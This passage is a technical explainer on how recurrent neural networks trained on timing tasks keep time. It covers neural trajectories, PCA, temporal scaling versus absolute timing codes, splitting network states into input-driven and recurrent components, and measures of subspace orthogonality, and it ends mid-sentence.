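# Reading a trained recurrent network's timing mechanism from its neural trajectories

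## Recurrent networks, trajectories and the ways a network can keep time

A recurrent neural network is a set of simple computing units that send signals to one another, so that its activity at one moment helps produce its activity at the next. Neuroscientists train such networks on timing tasks, such as responding three seconds after a cue, and then study how the trained networks keep time. This is easier to study in a network than in a brain because the researcher knows every connection and can record every unit. *The geometry of cognition* (Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool, 2026) describes trained networks as a way to generate and test hypotheses about mechanisms, which researchers can then compare with recordings from animals. Researchers usually analyze the neural trajectory, the path that the network's activity follows over a trial. This path is easy to plot, but it is much harder to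 infer from it how the network keeps time. Most of the difficulty is already visible in the equation that the network obeys.

### The network, its state and its trajectory

Goudar and Buonomano (2018), in *Encoding sensory and motor patterns as time-invariant trajectories in recurrent neural networks*, trained a network to turn spoken digits into handwriting. Each unit $i$ of that network follows a standard rule:

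$$\tau \frac{dx_i}{dt} = -x_i + \sum_j W^R_{ij}\, r_j + \sum_k W^I_{ik}\, y_k + I^{\text{noise}}_i, \qquad r_i = \tanh(x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the unit's activity and $r_i$ is its firing rate, the signal it sends to the other units. The tanh function keeps $r_i$ between −1 and 1. The leak term, $-x_i$, would on its own make the activity decay towards zero, removing about 63% of the remaining activity in each time constant $\tau$. The first sum adds the signals from other units, weighted by the recurrent weights $W^R$, and the second adds the external inputs $y$, weighted by the input weights $W^I$. The last term is random noise. A separate output unit takes its own weighted sum of the rates, and its peak or threshold crossing counts as the timed response.

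Goudar and Buonomano used a short time constant of 25 milliseconds. Hardy, Goudar and colleagues (2018), in *A model of temporal scaling correctly predicts that motor timing improves with speed*, used 50 milliseconds in networks whose slowest trained pattern lasted eight seconds, or 160 time constants. The leak would erase any trace of the cue long before the pattern ended. Timing over seconds must therefore come from the interactions between units or from the input.

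The list of all the activities $x_i$ at one moment is the network's state, and it is natural to treat it as a point in a space with one axis per unit. As the activities change the point moves, and its path is the trajectory. (Some analysts plot the rates $r_i$ instead. Since tanh never gives two activities the same rate, this bends the path without losing anything.) Take an invented network of three units and record it every 100 milliseconds:

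| Time (ms) | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.57 | −0.20 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.28 | 0.10 |
| 200 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 300 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 400 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.57 | −0.20 |

The last two columns come from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which activity varies most. PCA subtracts each unit's average, here 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and then computes how strongly each pair of units varies together. Units 1 and 2 each have a variance of 0.08 and vary identically, while unit 3 has a variance of 0.028 and is uncorrelated with both. The direction of greatest variance is therefore the diagonal along which units 1 and 2 rise together. The variance along it is 0.16 out of a total of 0.188, or 85%. The axis of unit 3 accounts for the other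 15%, and the third direction, along which units 1 and 2 would differ, has no variance. The trajectory is therefore an arch in a plane, and two numbers per moment describe it completely.

A three-dimensional plot can leave out much of the variance in a real network's activity. Zhou, Masmanidis and Buonomano (2022), in *Encoding time in neural dynamic regimes with distinct computational tradeoffs*, found that the first three components captured 88% of the variance in networks trained on one timing task but only 70% in networks trained on another. A curve alone also doesn't show when the network reached each state, so plots of timing networks usually include marks at equal time steps. Without them, fast and slow movement along the same path would look identical.

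### What can change the timing once training ends

Without the noise term, the right-hand side of the equation contains only the current activities, the current input and a set of weights that no longer change. The velocity of the state (the direction and speed of its movement) therefore depends only on where the state is and what input arrives. The past affects this velocity only through the current state.

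A network's state and input determine its velocity, so two trials that reach the same state and receive the same input from then on follow the same trajectory. A network with fixed weights can therefore produce a three-second interval on one trial and a six-second interval on another only if the trials differ in their input or in their initial condition, the state from which the timed part starts. The input may be tonic, meaning constant throughout the trial. Trainable time constants do not add a third way to vary the interval between trials. The networks in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) learn a separate $\tau$ for each unit, but these values, like the weights, are fixed after training.

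By the same reasoning, a usable timing trajectory must not return to an earlier state. Under constant input, a network that does so repeats the same loop, and an output unit that receives only the network's state produces the same output on each visit. Stine and Jazayeri (2025), in *Control Principles of Neural Dynamics Revealed by the Neurobiology of Timing*, therefore require trajectories that encode time to be untangled, with each position on the path matching one moment.

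It is less obvious how a constant input could change the speed of anything. In a linear network it cannot do so in the way one would like, as Stine and Jazayeri show by rearranging the equation: speeding up the whole course of activity would take different effective connections as well as a stronger input. A single linear unit makes the point. Give it a connection to itself of strength $w$ and a constant input $u$:

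$$\tau \frac{dx}{dt} = -(1-w)\,x + u$$

Its activity settles at $u/(1-w)$ with a time constant of $\tau/(1-w)$, which does not depend on $u$. A stronger input therefore makes the curve taller but does not speed it up, although the activity may cross a fixed threshold sooner.

Adding tanh to the loop changes the answer, because the slope of tanh is 1 at zero activity and only 0.42 at an activity of 1. With $w = 0.9$ and no input, the unit rests at zero, and small disturbances fade with a time constant of $\tau/(1-0.9)$, or $10\tau$. A constant input of about 0.31 moves the resting point to 1, where the self-connection is effectively weaker and the time constant is $\tau/(1-0.9\times0.42)$, or about $1.6\tau$. The input therefore makes the unit respond roughly six times faster without changing any weights. However, a single unit relaxing to rest is not a clock, and in a large network the input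 moves many units up or down their tanh curves at once, so the combined effect on speed is hard to predict.

### Three codes for a short and a long interval

Zhou and colleagues distinguish three ways one population of units can encode two intervals, and illustrate them with 100 artificial units and intervals of three and six seconds. In the six-second trial, the units become active one after another, each in a bell-shaped burst. The peaks are spaced evenly across the trial, so unit 20 peaks at 1.2 seconds and unit 80 at 4.8. The three codes differ in how these same units behave in the three-second trial.

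| Code | Unit 20 in the short trial | Unit 80 in the short trial | The two paths in PCA space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal scaling | Peaks at 0.6 s | Peaks at 2.4 s | Overlap; the short trial covers the path in half the time |
| Absolute timing | Peaks at 1.2 s | Does not reach its peak | The short path is the first half of the long one, at the same pace |
| Stimulus-specific timing | Peaks at an unrelated time | Peaks at an unrelated time | Separate |

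Scaling means $x_{\text{short}}(t) = x_{\text{long}}(2t)$, and absolute timing means $x_{\text{short}}(t) = x_{\text{long}}(t)$ for the first three seconds. A stimulus-specific code satisfies neither equation. Zhou and colleagues built their example of one by compressing the long trial and then shuffling the units. To classify a single unit, one can plot its activity in both trials on one time axis, then again with each trial stretched to the same length. The curves match in the first plot if the unit's timing is absolute and in the second if it scales.

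These are ideal types drawn from formulas, and the velocity rule limits how closely a network can follow them. Suppose a tonic input sets the interval a network produces, and its levels on two trials differ by $\Delta y$. At any state that both trials pass through, the leak and the recurrent signals are the same, so the two velocities differ by $W^I \Delta y/\tau$, which is the same vector everywhere. Absolute timing requires this difference to be zero while the paths coincide, so it is impossible when the two tonic inputs push the units differently from the start.

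An added tonic input cannot make a network retrace a curved path at exactly twice the speed. For the fast trial to move twice as fast as the slow one at every shared state, the input would have to add a vector equal to the slow velocity. But a tonic input adds the same vector at every state, so the slow velocity would have to be constant and the path a straight line. The input can instead move the state onto a neighbouring path of similar shape. Hardy and colleagues saw this in their networks, where the trajectories for different speeds ran side by side and never touched. Where such trajectories overlap in a PCA plot, the projection has hidden the gap between them.

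Brief cues, by contrast, leave the network with different initial conditions but the same input afterwards. Paths that start far apart can take almost any course as long as they don't meet before the response, so they can easily be stimulus-specific, though they can also be related. Zhou and colleagues trained networks on one task with a tonic cue and another with brief cues. They found all three kinds of unit in both tasks, but scaling units were the most common with the tonic cue and stimulus-specific units were the most common with brief cues. A single unit can also be mixed, keeping absolute time early in the trial and scaling later.

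Ramps and neural sequences, the two most common patterns in the timing literature, describe how activity unfolds within one interval, whereas the three codes describe how two intervals relate. In a ramp, a unit's rate climbs steadily until it reaches a threshold and triggers the response. A ramp can fit any of the three codes. If the network doubles the interval by halving the slope, the code is temporal scaling. If it keeps the slope and doubles the threshold, the code is absolute. If one set of units ramps for the short interval and another set for the long, the code is stimulus-specific. Stine and Jazayeri warn that even the simple ramp is awkward to control in a recurrent network, because a stronger tonic input may also shift the units' baseline or push them out of their linear range, and the threshold would then have to move too.

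In a neural sequence, each unit is active briefly, and activity passes from one group of units to the next. The artificial units above form a sequence, and a sequence can follow any of the three codes. Murray and Escola (2017), in *Learning multiple variable-speed sequences in striatum via cortical tutoring*, built a model of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. The model's sequences run at adjustable speeds, including speeds it had not learned. In *Learning sequence timing and control of replay speed in networks* (2026), a background input to a network of spiking neurons sets how fast a learned sequence replays. The number of neurons this network needs to cover an interval trades off against the range of speeds available.

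In state space, a pure ramp is a straight line, while a sequence keeps turning as activity moves from one set of axes to another, so it occupies more dimensions. Stine and Jazayeri advise against inferring the timing scheme from the number of dimensions, since noise, nonlinearity and fluctuating inputs also raise that number. The scheme also can't be inferred from the output alone. Zhou and colleagues trained their networks to produce a ramp at the output unit, but relatively few of the units inside ramped, and most took part in something closer to a sequence.

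### How such networks are trained

The training method determines how much of a trajectory's shape the experimenter imposed. Innate training builds on FORCE learning, which Sussillo and Abbott (2009) described in *Generating Coherent Patterns of Activity from Chaotic Neural Networks*. FORCE learning adjusts connection strengths to turn a network's chaotic spontaneous activity into a desired pattern. In chaotic activity, tiny differences between two trials grow until the trials have nothing in common. Innate training teaches the units to reproduce activity the network can already generate. The experimenter runs the untrained network once, usually without noise, and stores each unit's activity as that unit's target. The network then runs repeatedly with noise and from random starting states, while a learning rule compares each unit with its target every few milliseconds and corrects its incoming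 weights. As a result, the network learns to return to the original trajectory after a disturbance. The output unit learns its task only after this training is complete.

Hardy and colleagues used this method for temporal scaling. They recorded a two-second pattern under a speed input of 0.3, stretched the recording fourfold to eight seconds, and trained the network to produce the stretched copy under a speed input of 0.075. The slow trajectory therefore has the shape of the fast one because the experimenters trained the network to produce that shape. The only discovery is that the network interpolated, producing the pattern at intermediate speeds when given intermediate inputs it had not been trained on. Networks trained at a single speed could produce the pattern only at 0.9 to 1.15 times that speed.

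Backpropagation through time trains a network's output without specifying its internal activity. The experimenter defines the desired output, simulates the trial in small steps, and works backwards through them to calculate how a slight change in each weight would alter the output error, then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. Zhou and colleagues used this kind of gradient descent, with steps of 20 milliseconds, until the output was correctly timed in more than 97% of test trials. Their error measure did not include the path of the network's state, so the codes they found emerged from training on the task and were not imposed. A drawback of leaving this activity unconstrained is that the trained network may not generalise well to new speeds. Hardy and colleagues found this when they used backpropagation through time on their pattern of five taps, although networks trained to produce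 a simple ramp did generalise well.

### From a picture to a mechanism

A trajectory plot describes what the network did. To explain how the network keeps time, a mechanistic reading also has to identify the quantity that sets the interval and predict how the interval will change when that quantity changes and the weights stay fixed. Bayones and colleagues summarise the best-known account, which comes from a 2018 study of monkeys and trained networks. In that account, the input determines where the trajectory begins and ends and how fast the state travels between the two, while the recurrent connections determine the route. The account can be tested because it implies that a new input level should change the interval and leave the route much the same.

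Hardy and colleagues lowered the speed input halfway through a fast trial. The network's state moved to the slow trajectory and continued at the slow pace. This suggests that the speed input affected the pace during the trial, and not only through the starting state it helped to set.

Neural recordings alone can leave a timing mechanism unclear. The frontal cortex and the striatum are both necessary for timing, and activity in both ramps before a movement, with slopes that predict when it will come. Yang, Inagaki and colleagues (2025) point out in *Integrator dynamics in the cortico-basal ganglia loop for flexible motor timing* that the two ramps are too alike to show which region does what, so they perturbed the circuit instead.

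## Splitting a network's activity into input-driven and recurrent parts

In a simulated network, a researcher can use a few lines of algebra to calculate how much of the current state came directly from the external input and how much came through the network's recurrent connections. Goudar and Buonomano did this to find out why their network responded similarly to different recordings of the same spoken digit. The results are easy to misread because the activity that comes through the recurrent connections also depends on earlier input.

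### From the network equation to two components

Goudar and Buonomano simulated their network in steps of 1 millisecond with Euler's method, which treats the rate of change as constant within each step. With the noise switched off and time measured in milliseconds, each new state is the previous state plus one step of change:

$$\mathbf{x}(t) = \mathbf{x}(t-1) + \frac{1}{\tau}\left[-\mathbf{x}(t-1) + W^R\,\mathbf{r}(t-1) + W^I\,\mathbf{y}(t-1)\right]$$

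(The preprint by Goudar and Buonomano omits a pair of brackets at this step, so that $1/\tau$ seems to multiply only the recurrent signals. Its later lines are correct.) Let $\mathbf{R}(t)$ stand for $W^R\mathbf{r}(t-1)$, the signals arriving from other units, and $\mathbf{I}(t)$ for $W^I\mathbf{y}(t-1)$, the external input as the units receive it. Grouping the terms gives

$$\mathbf{x}(t) = a\,\mathbf{x}(t-1) + b\,\mathbf{R}(t) + b\,\mathbf{I}(t), \qquad a = 1-\frac{1}{\tau}, \quad b = \frac{1}{\tau}$$

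With a time constant of 25 milliseconds, $a$ is 0.96 and $b$ is 0.04, so in each millisecond a unit keeps 96% of its activity and adds 4% of the signals that reach it.

The same rule expresses $\mathbf{x}(t-1)$ in terms of $\mathbf{x}(t-2)$, and so on back to the start of the trial. After two steps, for example, the state is $a^2\mathbf{x}(0) + b[a\mathbf{R}(1)+\mathbf{R}(2)] + b[a\mathbf{I}(1)+\mathbf{I}(2)]$. After $t$ steps it is

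$$\mathbf{x}(t) = \underbrace{a^t\,\mathbf{x}(0) + b\sum_{k=1}^{t} a^{t-k}\,\mathbf{R}(k)}_{\text{recurrent component}} + \underbrace{b\sum_{k=1}^{t} a^{t-k}\,\mathbf{I}(k)}_{\text{input component}}$$

The input component is a weighted sum of past external input. A signal's weight halves about every 17 milliseconds, so the last 75 milliseconds account for 95% of the total weight. The recurrent component is a sum of the signals from other units, weighted in the same way, plus what remains of the initial state.

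An invented example with a single unit shows the arithmetic. The unit starts at 0.5 and connects to itself with strength 1.5, with this self-connection standing in for the rest of a network. It receives an external input of 5 for two steps, and then the input stops.

| Time (ms) | Remaining initial state | Filtered recurrent signals | Input component | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5000 | 0 | 0 | 0.5000 |
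| 1 | 0.4800 | 0.0277 | 0.2000 | 0.7077 |
| 2 | 0.4608 | 0.0632 | 0.3920 | 0.9160 |
| 3 | 0.4424 | 0.1041 | 0.3763 | 0.9228 |

In the first step, the unit sends itself a signal of 1.5 × tanh(0.5), or 0.693, and 4% of that, or 0.0277, is added. The external input adds 4% of 5, or 0.2. By the third step the external input has stopped, so the input component decays while the recurrent signals keep building up.

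The input component depends only on the external input, the input weights and the time constant, so a researcher can calculate it without running the network. Innate training leaves the input weights fixed, so a given recording produces the same input component before and after training. Subtracting this component from the simulated state gives the recurrent component, even without the recurrent weights. If those weights are available, also calculating the recurrent component from them is a useful check on the code.

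The input component is also confined to a 12-dimensional subspace in Goudar and Buonomano's 2,100-unit network, because they converted each spoken digit into 12 frequency channels and fed each channel to its own block of 175 units. This component grows in proportion to the input, whereas the recurrent signals have an upper limit because tanh never exceeds 1, so a strong enough input must dominate the state. Goudar and Buonomano saw this when they raised the input's amplitude. The trajectories took on the low dimensionality of the sound itself, and training made little difference.

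### Splitting the distance between two trajectories

The split also applies to differences between trials. Suppose two recordings of the same length drive a network from the same initial state. Write $\overline{\Delta\mathbf{R}}$ for the difference between their recurrent components at some moment and $\overline{\Delta\mathbf{I}}$ for the difference between their input components. The difference between the two states is the sum of these vectors, so the squared distance between the trajectories is

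$$\|\Delta\mathbf{x}\|^2 = \|\overline{\Delta\mathbf{R}}\|^2 + \|\overline{\Delta\mathbf{I}}\|^2 + 2\,\overline{\Delta\mathbf{R}}\cdot\overline{\Delta\mathbf{I}}$$

The last term is the interaction. It is zero when the two differences are at right angles, positive when they point in broadly the same direction, and negative when they oppose each other. Let the input difference be (3, 0), with a squared length of 9, and consider three recurrent differences:

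| Recurrent difference | Recurrent term | Interaction | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 5 | +12 | 26 |
| (−2, 1) | 5 | −12 | 2 |
| (−2, 4) | 20 | −12 | 17 |

In the second row, the recurrent signals cancel most of the difference that the input created. The third row has the same negative interaction, but the trajectories end up further apart than the input alone would have put them, because the recurrent difference adds more in a new direction than it cancels. The recurrent signals bring the trajectories closer overall only when the interaction is negative and larger in magnitude than the recurrent term.

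### The spectral-noise experiment

Goudar and Buonomano used this expansion to study spectral noise, which they define as the difference between the external input from one recording of a digit and that from a template recording of the same digit. They first stretched or compressed every recording of a digit to the same duration, so that differences in speaking rate could not affect the result. They then trained a 2,100-unit network on three recordings of each of the ten digits by one speaker, and tested it on seven other recordings of each.

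They also built two kinds of artificial noise and tested 30 examples of each per digit. They used PCA to describe the natural noise as a set of directions, with a time course along each. About 11 directions accounted for 99% of its variance. For shuffled noise, they kept the time courses but reassigned them among the natural directions. For orthogonal noise, they replaced the natural directions with new ones at right angles to all of them. Both kinds matched the natural noise in magnitude, temporal structure and number of dimensions.

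In the untrained network, all these inputs pushed the trajectory far from the template's, and by similar amounts. In the trained network, the distance was smallest for the training recordings, larger for new recordings, larger still for shuffled noise, and largest for orthogonal noise.

The improvement came entirely from the recurrent component, because the input component of each recording was the same before and after training. In the untrained network, natural and artificial noise both produced large recurrent differences, which were orthogonal to the input differences and so did not cancel them. After training, natural noise produced smaller recurrent differences that pointed against the input differences, making the interaction term in the expansion negative. The recurrent signals did not suppress artificial noise in this way.

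Part of this result follows from the training method. Goudar and Buonomano trained the network to follow one target trajectory for all recordings of a digit. A network that learned this target perfectly would produce the same trajectory for every training recording of that digit, so $\Delta\mathbf{x}$ would be zero and $\overline{\Delta\mathbf{R}}$ would have to equal $-\overline{\Delta\mathbf{I}}$ at every moment. The more informative findings are that the suppression extended to new recordings and failed for shuffled noise. The network had apparently learned how natural recordings vary, including which variations occur at each point in a word.

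The failure on orthogonal noise is less surprising. Eleven natural directions and eleven new ones at right angles to them require 22 dimensions, but the sound has only 12 channels. The experimenters must therefore have added this noise to the units' net inputs, mostly in patterns that no sound could produce through the network's input weights. Shuffled noise used only directions found in real speech, so it is the fairer test of what the network learned.

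A negative interaction can also arise without learning. In *High-dimensional dynamics in low-dimensional networks*, Wan and Rosenbaum (2025) simulated untrained linear networks. In one of these networks, the connections oppose activity along one direction with a strength of 10. With a constant input of 1 along that direction, activity settles at 1/(1 + 10), or about 0.09, because the recurrent signals contribute −0.91. In the simulation, the response to an input in this direction was more than 11 times smaller than the response to one in a random direction.

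Wan and Rosenbaum's result shows why the untrained control matters. If Goudar and Buonomano had measured only the trained network, they could not have attributed the cancellation to training. The result is not an alternative explanation of the digit experiment, because Wan and Rosenbaum analyzed networks that stay close to a stable resting point, while the network Goudar and Buonomano trained was initially chaotic.

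### Why the recurrent component still contains past input

The input component contains only what arrived from outside and has not yet leaked away. Anything that the input caused by way of the connections counts as recurrent. The formula for the recurrent signals makes this explicit, with $\mathbf{x}_R$ for the recurrent component and $\mathbf{x}_I$ for the input component:

$$\mathbf{R}(t) = W^R \tanh\big(\mathbf{x}_R(t-1) + \mathbf{x}_I(t-1)\big)$$

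Because tanh acts on the sum, the recurrent signals don't divide into separate parts due to $\mathbf{x}_R$ and $\mathbf{x}_I$. The size of the effect can be measured by running the invented unit again without external input. Its activity then reaches 0.523 after 3 milliseconds, compared with 0.923 with the input. The input therefore raised the activity by 0.399 (calculated from unrounded values), of which 0.376 appears in the input component and 0.023 in the recurrent component.

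The second share can grow until it accounts for essentially all of the activity. Suppose the same unit starts at zero, where it would stay if undisturbed, and receives the same two-step input. After 100 milliseconds the input component has fallen below 0.01, but the unit's own signal keeps pushing its activity up until it settles at about 1.29. The split assigns essentially all of this activity to the recurrent component, although there would have been none without the input. A brief cue in a timing task can have a similar lasting effect.

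Another way of splitting the activity attributes such effects to the input. *ITNet* (2026) writes a recurrent network's state as the sum of a free response, which is the path the network would have followed from the same initial state with no input, and the accumulated effect of the input. For the unit that starts at zero, the free response is zero, so the whole 1.29 counts as an effect of the input. This split is better for measuring what difference the input made. But it requires a second simulation, and the effect of each piece of input depends on the network's state when that input arrived. In a chaotic network, the paths with and without input soon have little in common, so the difference between them is a poor measure of what the input contributed at any particular moment.

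In low-rank networks the dependence on past input takes a simpler form. The connection matrix of such a network combines only a few patterns, so the recurrent signals can push the state in only a few directions. Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues (2020), in *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks*, describe the state with one variable $\kappa_I$ for the input's direction and one variable $\kappa_r$ for each recurrent direction. With a single external input $u$, the equations are

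$$\tau\frac{d\kappa_I}{dt} = -\kappa_I + u(t), \qquad \tau\frac{d\kappa_r}{dt} = -\kappa_r + \kappa_r^{\text{rec}}$$

The equation for $\kappa_I$ contains no recurrent variable, but the term $\kappa_r^{\text{rec}}$ is a weighted average of the units' firing rates, which depend on both $\kappa_I$ and the recurrent variables. The input component therefore affects the recurrent component but is not affected by it.

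*Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (2017) analyzes the case of a single recurrent direction and a constant input. On average, the activity lies in the plane that contains this direction and the input pattern. How far the activity extends along the recurrent direction depends partly on how well the input matches another pattern, which determines what the recurrent connections respond to. Finding that the input and recurrent components are orthogonal therefore does not rule out that the input controls the recurrent component.

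### Splitting the drive at one moment

Splitting the state is less useful when the external input is constant. Hardy and colleagues switched on their speed input 250 milliseconds, or five of their network's time constants, before the timed period began. By the start of that period, the speed input's contribution to the input component had reached more than 99% of its final value and had practically stopped changing. All the movement of the state then belonged to the recurrent component, apart from a fading remnant of the cue, so the split could not show how the speed input affected that movement.

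They therefore split the drive, the terms that add up to the state's rate of change at one moment:

$$\frac{d\mathbf{x}}{dt} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{\tau}W^I\mathbf{y}}_{\text{input}} \; \underbrace{-\,\frac{1}{\tau}\mathbf{x}}_{\text{decay}} \; + \; \underbrace{\frac{1}{\tau}W^R\mathbf{r}}_{\text{recurrent}}$$

Each term is an arrow in state space, and the decay arrow always points towards the origin. Because decay has its own term here, a researcher can see how strongly it opposes the recurrent signals. Splitting the state gives no separate decay part, because each component decays on its own.

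Three arrows span at most three dimensions, even in a network of 1,800 units like this one. To find axes for them, Hardy and colleagues used the Gram-Schmidt procedure, which turns a list of arrows into perpendicular axes by removing from each arrow whatever lies along the axes already chosen. They took the input first, then decay, then the recurrent drive. A small example, in arbitrary units, uses an input drive of (1, 0, 0), a decay drive of (−0.5, −1, 0) and a recurrent drive of (−0.3, 0.8, 0.6):

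1. The input drive already has length 1, so the input axis is (1, 0, 0).
2. Removing the part of the decay drive that lies along the input axis leaves (0, −1, 0), which becomes the decay axis.
3. Removing the parts of the recurrent drive that lie along the input and decay axes leaves (0, 0, 0.6). Scaled to length 1, this gives the recurrent axis, (0, 0, 1).

The decay and recurrent axes define what Hardy and colleagues call the internal drive plane. Because they took the input first, this plane contains none of the input drive, and a different order would generally give a different plane. In the example, the decay drive has coordinates (1, 0) in the plane and the recurrent drive has coordinates (−0.8, 0.6). The angle between them is about 143 degrees, so they largely oppose each other. The total drive is only 0.66 long, although each of the three drives has a length of at least 1. The lengths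 alone are therefore a poor guide to how fast the state moves. Hardy and colleagues traced their network's changes of speed to the angle between the decay and recurrent drives.

The axes are exact only for the moment in the trial used to calculate them. To draw a slow and a fast trajectory on one plane, Hardy and colleagues averaged each drive over a short run of time steps and calculated the axes from the averages. These shared axes do not capture every arrow completely, but the loss was negligible because each run lasted only a small fraction of the 50-millisecond time constant. The loss could be larger for a plane calculated from an entire trial.

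Splitting the state shows how much of the network's current position, or of the distance between two trajectories, came directly from recent input. This suits inputs that vary over time, such as speech. Splitting the drive shows which forces are moving the state at a given moment and how much they cancel each other, so it is better for studying why a trajectory under constant input moves quickly or slowly.

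### Choices that affect the result

Both splits apply to the activities $x_i$ but not to the firing rates $r_i$, because the tanh of a sum is not the sum of the tanhs. Goudar and Buonomano used activities for their components but firing rates for the overall distances between trajectories, so the three terms of the expansion do not add up to the distances they report. For example, activities of 2 and 3 differ by 1, but the corresponding firing rates, 0.964 and 0.995, differ by only 0.031. Two strongly active units may therefore differ greatly in activity but send almost the same signal.

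The expansion of the distance also assumes a common initial state, which Goudar and Buonomano used in these tests. If the initial states differ, the recurrent difference gains an extra term, $a^t\Delta\mathbf{x}(0)$. That term is small after 100 milliseconds, when $a^t$ is less than 0.02. But the initial difference also alters the recurrent signals, and a chaotic network can amplify that effect long after the term has faded.

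They also switched off the background noise during the analysis. Noise would add another leak-filtered sum to the state, and a researcher who found the recurrent component by subtraction would mistakenly include that sum in it. Without the noise, any difference between trajectories comes from the recordings, but the results do not measure how well the network resists background noise.

The state can be split this way because the external input enters the network equation outside the tanh function. *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification* instead models firing rates directly, with each unit passing its combined external and recurrent input through a nonlinear function. Filtering the two inputs separately would therefore not recover the unit's activity.

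The split is harder to make in recordings from animals, because the researcher usually knows neither the input weights nor all the inputs to the recorded neurons. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* reports that its analyses could not determine whether a change in context had altered the sensory input or the recurrent dynamics. One approach, used by Vahidi, Sani and Shanechi (2025) in *BRAID*, is to train a recurrent network on both neural recordings and measured inputs, with a forecasting objective added to help separate the population's own dynamics from the effects of those inputs. Such a model can account only for measured inputs, and its split is an estimate, whereas the split in a simulated network is exact.

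## Testing whether the input and recurrent subspaces are orthogonal

Goudar and Buonomano also played their network the same digits at different speeds, and here they made the stronger claim that the trained network's input and recurrent subspaces are orthogonal. They write that this implies the network integrates external input independently of recurrent input. They report the orthogonality in one sentence, marked "data not shown", and give neither the measure nor the number of dimensions they compared. Both matter because small subspaces of a 2,100-unit network are nearly orthogonal by default. Even exact orthogonality would not show independence, because a recurrent component can be orthogonal to the input component and still depend on it entirely.

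### Measures of orthogonality

Two subspaces are orthogonal if every direction in one is at right angles to every direction in the other. The interaction term, $2\,\overline{\Delta\mathbf{R}}\cdot\overline{\Delta\mathbf{I}}$, compares only one pair of directions at each moment. It is always zero when the subspaces are orthogonal, but it can also be zero when they are not. Suppose the input and recurrent differences circle in the same plane, with the recurrent difference a quarter-turn behind. The interaction term is then zero at every moment, although the two subspaces are identical.

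Principal angles compare whole subspaces. Abbott, Rajan and Sompolinsky (2009), in *Interactions between Intrinsic and Stimulus-Evoked Activity in Recurrent Neural Networks*, define them one at a time. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle between directions at right angles to the pair already chosen, and so on. To calculate them, let the columns of $V_I$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the input subspace, and let $V_R$ do the same for the recurrent subspace. If the subspaces have $p$ and $q$ dimensions, the cosines of the angles are the singular values of a $p \times q$ matrix:

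$$\cos\theta_i = \sigma_i\big(V_I^{\top} V_R\big), \qquad i = 1, \dots, \min(p,q)$$

Researchers differ on which angle to report. *Inferring Stimulus Selectivity from the Spatial Structure of Neural Network Dynamics* (Rajan, Abbott and Sompolinsky, 2010) uses the largest, whereas *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) uses the smallest. Showing that the subspaces are orthogonal requires the smallest, because if it is 90 degrees, all the others are too. A largest angle of 90 degrees shows only that the smaller subspace contains at least one direction orthogonal to the entire other subspace.

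Principal angles ignore how much activity each direction carries. The alignment index takes this into account. Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016), in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, devised it to compare a monkey's neural activity before and during a reach. Applied to the two components of a network, it becomes

$$A = \frac{\operatorname{Tr}\big(V_I^{\top} C_R V_I\big)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i(C_R)}$$

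where $C_R$ is the covariance matrix of the recurrent component and $V_I$ holds the $k$ leading principal components of the input component. The numerator is the recurrent variance that lies in the input subspace. The denominator is the most that any $k$ dimensions could capture, so the index runs from 0 to 1.

These measures can give very different results. In a hypothetical three-unit network, the recurrent component has variance 9 along axis 1 and 1 along axis 2, and the input component has variance 4 along axis 2 and 6 along axis 3. The planes spanned by the two components share axis 2.

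| Measure, with two dimensions kept for each component | Value |
|---|---|
| Largest principal angle | 90° |
| Smallest principal angle | 0° |
| Mean squared cosine | 0.5 |
| Alignment index: share of recurrent variance in the input plane | 0.1 |
| Alignment index: share of input variance in the recurrent plane | 0.4 |

### How the cut-off changes the answer

In the same example, a 90% variance threshold retains only axis 1 for the recurrent component, so the subspaces are orthogonal. A 95% threshold also retains axis 2, and the smallest angle between the subspaces falls from 90 degrees to zero.

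Rajan and colleagues saw a similar effect in a simulated network of 1,000 units with random connections. Without input, its activity was chaotic. A strong 5-hertz input suppressed the chaos and drove the state around an almost circular loop in two dimensions. They measured the angle between the plane of this loop and the first $m$ principal components of the chaotic activity. With small $m$ the angle was close to 90 degrees, as for random subspaces. It fell quickly as they added components, and it must reach zero when $m$ equals the number of units. A researcher could therefore describe the driven activity as nearly orthogonal to the spontaneous activity or as largely contained in it, depending on $m$. Plotting the angle against $m$ avoids the choice. (They compared a network's activity in two conditions, which is a different matter from comparing the two components of one state.)

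In Goudar and Buonomano's network, finding the input subspace doesn't require choosing how many dimensions to keep. The 12 sound channels feed separate blocks of units, so their weight vectors are mutually perpendicular and, scaled to length 1, give $V_I$ exactly. The recurrent subspace does require that choice, because a random matrix of recurrent weights can push the state in practically any direction, and with enough dimensions the subspace would include the input subspace. Any finding of orthogonality therefore applies only to the leading recurrent dimensions, and it means little unless the researcher reports how many were kept.

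A variance rule also makes it harder to compare a network before and after training. If training concentrates the activity in fewer dimensions, the rule keeps fewer of them, and the overlap may shrink for that reason alone. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026) therefore fixes the number of dimensions across all training stages of each model. Even with a fixed number, the leading directions may be unreliable, because slight changes in the data can rotate two directions with almost equal variance or swap their order. *Does LeWorldModel Preserve Local Action Geometry?* (2026) handles this by reporting the gaps between successive variances and summarising angles only where the gaps are large enough.

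When the input is tonic, the input component stops varying within a trial once it settles, so PCA finds no input subspace. The researcher can instead take the direction from the input weights or pool trials with different input levels.

### What chance alone produces

The squared coordinates of a vector of length 1 add up to 1. If the vector points in a random direction among $N$ units, each squared coordinate therefore averages $1/N$. The same holds for its squared cosine with any fixed direction. In a large network the cosine is close to normally distributed, so its typical absolute value is

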